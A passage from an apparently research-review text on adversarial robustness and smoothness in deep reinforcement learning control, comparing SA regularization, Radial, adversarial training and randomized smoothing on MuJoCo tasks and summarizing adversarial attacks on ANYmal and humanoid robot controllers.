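| Radial + SA | 5272 → 4614 | 2877 → 1054 | 4588 → 3977 |

The SA penalty alone preserved 77% of the return on HalfCheetah, 32% on Hopper and 7% on Walker. The comparison included no undefended policy, but Li and colleagues tested undefended policies with the same budgets, and their returns fell to −213, 79 and 336. Relative to those figures, the benefit of SA was very large on HalfCheetah, substantial on Hopper and almost none on Walker, although the two sets of results come from different policies and adversaries.

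Adding SA to another method had a much more consistent effect, raising the worst return in all six combinations by 195 to 4,486 points. The clean return fell in four combinations and rose in the other two, which combined SA with Radial on HalfCheetah and Walker. This is good evidence that making a policy less sensitive to its observations helps against trained adversaries, even if a sensitivity penalty is not always enough on its own.

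The penalty weight probably explains much of the failure on Walker. The adaptive version raises the weight when an estimated limit on the loss under attack exceeds a chosen fraction of the return, and lowers it otherwise. It preserved a return of 3,866 on Walker, almost ten times as much as the fixed weight did, and lost only 6% of the clean return. Andam and colleagues had also searched for good fixed weights, but they first selected policies by clean return, which may have favoured low weights.

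Stronger regularization did not always help. Under the Robust SARSA attack, the adaptive version did best on Walker with a target loss of at most 10%, but best on HalfCheetah with a target of up to 50%. On Hopper, no method achieved a worst-case reward above 1,487. The other methods did about as poorly as the smoothness penalty, which suggests that a one-legged robot has little room for error.

These results are somewhat optimistic for all the methods. Andam and colleagues ran the full evaluation on several policies per method and reported the one that performed best under attack. They also reported interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. Their table gives returns but no smoothness scores, so it is unclear which policies would run smoothly on a motor.

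Randomized smoothing, which includes the policy smoothing of Kumar and colleagues, has a weaker record under attack. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) finds that, without an attack, earlier smoothed agents earned much less reward than unsmoothed agents. Under attack, smoothed discrete-action agents trained with Q-learning did no better than unsmoothed agents, and smoothed agents trained with PPO did only marginally better. The paper reports that its new training algorithms improve performance both with and without an attack.

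### Whether robustness has to cost return

Li and colleagues also trained policies directly against the strongest adversary. This raised the worst return on all four tasks, from 79 to 1,001 on Hopper, 336 to 1,270 on Walker, −213 to 1,079 on HalfCheetah and −3,107 to 1,648 on Ant. It also lowered the clean return by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. On HalfCheetah, the undefended policy's return under random noise was more than three times the adversarially trained policy's return with perfect observations.

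Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the training process, not to an unavoidable conflict between robustness and reward. If the adversary can only show observations that call for the same best action as the true state, one policy is best both with and without an attack. But gradient-based training may never find that policy, because it can stop wherever no small change improves the current one. According to Li and colleagues, a very strong adversary creates many such stopping points, where the policy is robust but earns little reward. They propose adjusting the adversary's strength during training and report better results than with ordinary adversarial training.

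The restriction on the adversary excludes the three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, in which a false observation could hide which action was right. The restriction also fits motor control poorly. In the tracking problem, for example, the best action equals the gap, so no two gaps share a best action. Even in such problems, performance without an attack need not conflict with robustness. In the one-dimensional example where the distance grows by 20% per step, a gain of 1.2 removes the whole distance in one step without an attack, and also keeps the worst distance under attack as small as any constant gain can.

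If Li and colleagues are right, a strong smoothness penalty could trap a policy in a similar way, since it also rewards policies that hardly react. That would fit the results for CATS, where gradually raising the penalty usually preserved more return than applying it at full strength from the start.

### Methods developed for hardware

None of these attack experiments covers the methods that engineers use to reduce jitter on robots. A limited search of preprints for CAPS, L2C2, LipsNet and Lipschitz-constrained policies found no tests against gradient-based or trained adversaries. Such tests may exist, because the search did not cover Grad-CAPS, ASAP or LipsNet++ by name, or work not available as a preprint. A lack of tests would not be surprising, because these methods have a different purpose. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes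 that earlier Lipschitz-constrained humanoid controllers mainly aimed to reduce oscillation.

Researchers have attacked walking robots, though without comparing smooth and rough controllers. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In simulation, they applied forces of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis to a robot running a simple controller. Four standard tests, most of them with random pushes, never made it fall in 1,000 trials, while a trained adversary succeeded every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics who were invited to topple it with a joystick, only three succeeded within five minutes.

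The second controller had already performed well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments. The adversary could falsify the robot's roll, pitch and yaw by up to 3 degrees and issue velocity commands of up to 0.5 metres per second along each axis. Together, these made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground. When Shi and colleagues limited the orientation errors to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the robot. It also failed when they allowed errors of up to 3 degrees but removed the adversary's velocity commands.

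These errors are realistic in size, since the robot's own orientation estimate was at times off by almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. To make the errors change at a realistic rate too, Shi and colleagues penalized an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the adversary's network and allowed each error to change by at most 0.3 degrees per 0.02-second step. Without the penalty, the adversary's errors switched rapidly between extremes, which real estimation errors don't do.

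An attack can therefore be smooth and still make a robot fall, much as a constant error does the most harm to the one-dimensional policy with a gain of 0.3. Reducing the policy's slope would weaken its response to a false lean of 3 degrees, but also to a real one.

Legged-robot training commonly penalizes action changes, so these controllers may already have been fairly smooth. The experiments do not show whether more smoothing would have helped. Further training in simulation, with the learned adversary present 5% of the time, did help. New adversaries then failed to topple the robot even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the average speed-tracking error changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second on the tested terrains.

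Shi and colleagues also found that an adversary rewarded for reducing the controller's own reward did not make the robot fall. They explain that this reward directs the adversary toward causing poor speed tracking and high torques. A robot that keeps most of its return under such an attack could therefore still be easy to topple. *Keep on Going* (2025), which uses trained adversaries to improve walking and whole-body control policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid, instead rewards its adversary for attacking in unsafe states.

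### Smoothness after adversarial training

Making a policy more robust can make it either smoother or less smooth. In the one-dimensional example, training against the worst observation errors should move the gain toward 1.2, which would flatten a policy that starts with a gain of 2 and steepen one that starts at 0.3. Adversarial training may often make unregularized policies smoother, since many of them react too sharply, but it could make a heavily smoothed policy rougher.

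A search found no adversarially trained policies rated on the smoothness score, and the available measurements are indirect. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) trained five policies against an adversary that altered their actions instead of their observations. The three that became robust took significantly more extreme actions than before. This suggests more forceful control, but not necessarily more jitter, because a policy can hold a command at its limit without changing it.

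On ANYmal, adversarial training raised the average joint torque by up to 0.42 newton-metres on some terrains and lowered it by 1.76 on rough ground. Average torque also gives little indication of how often the commands change.
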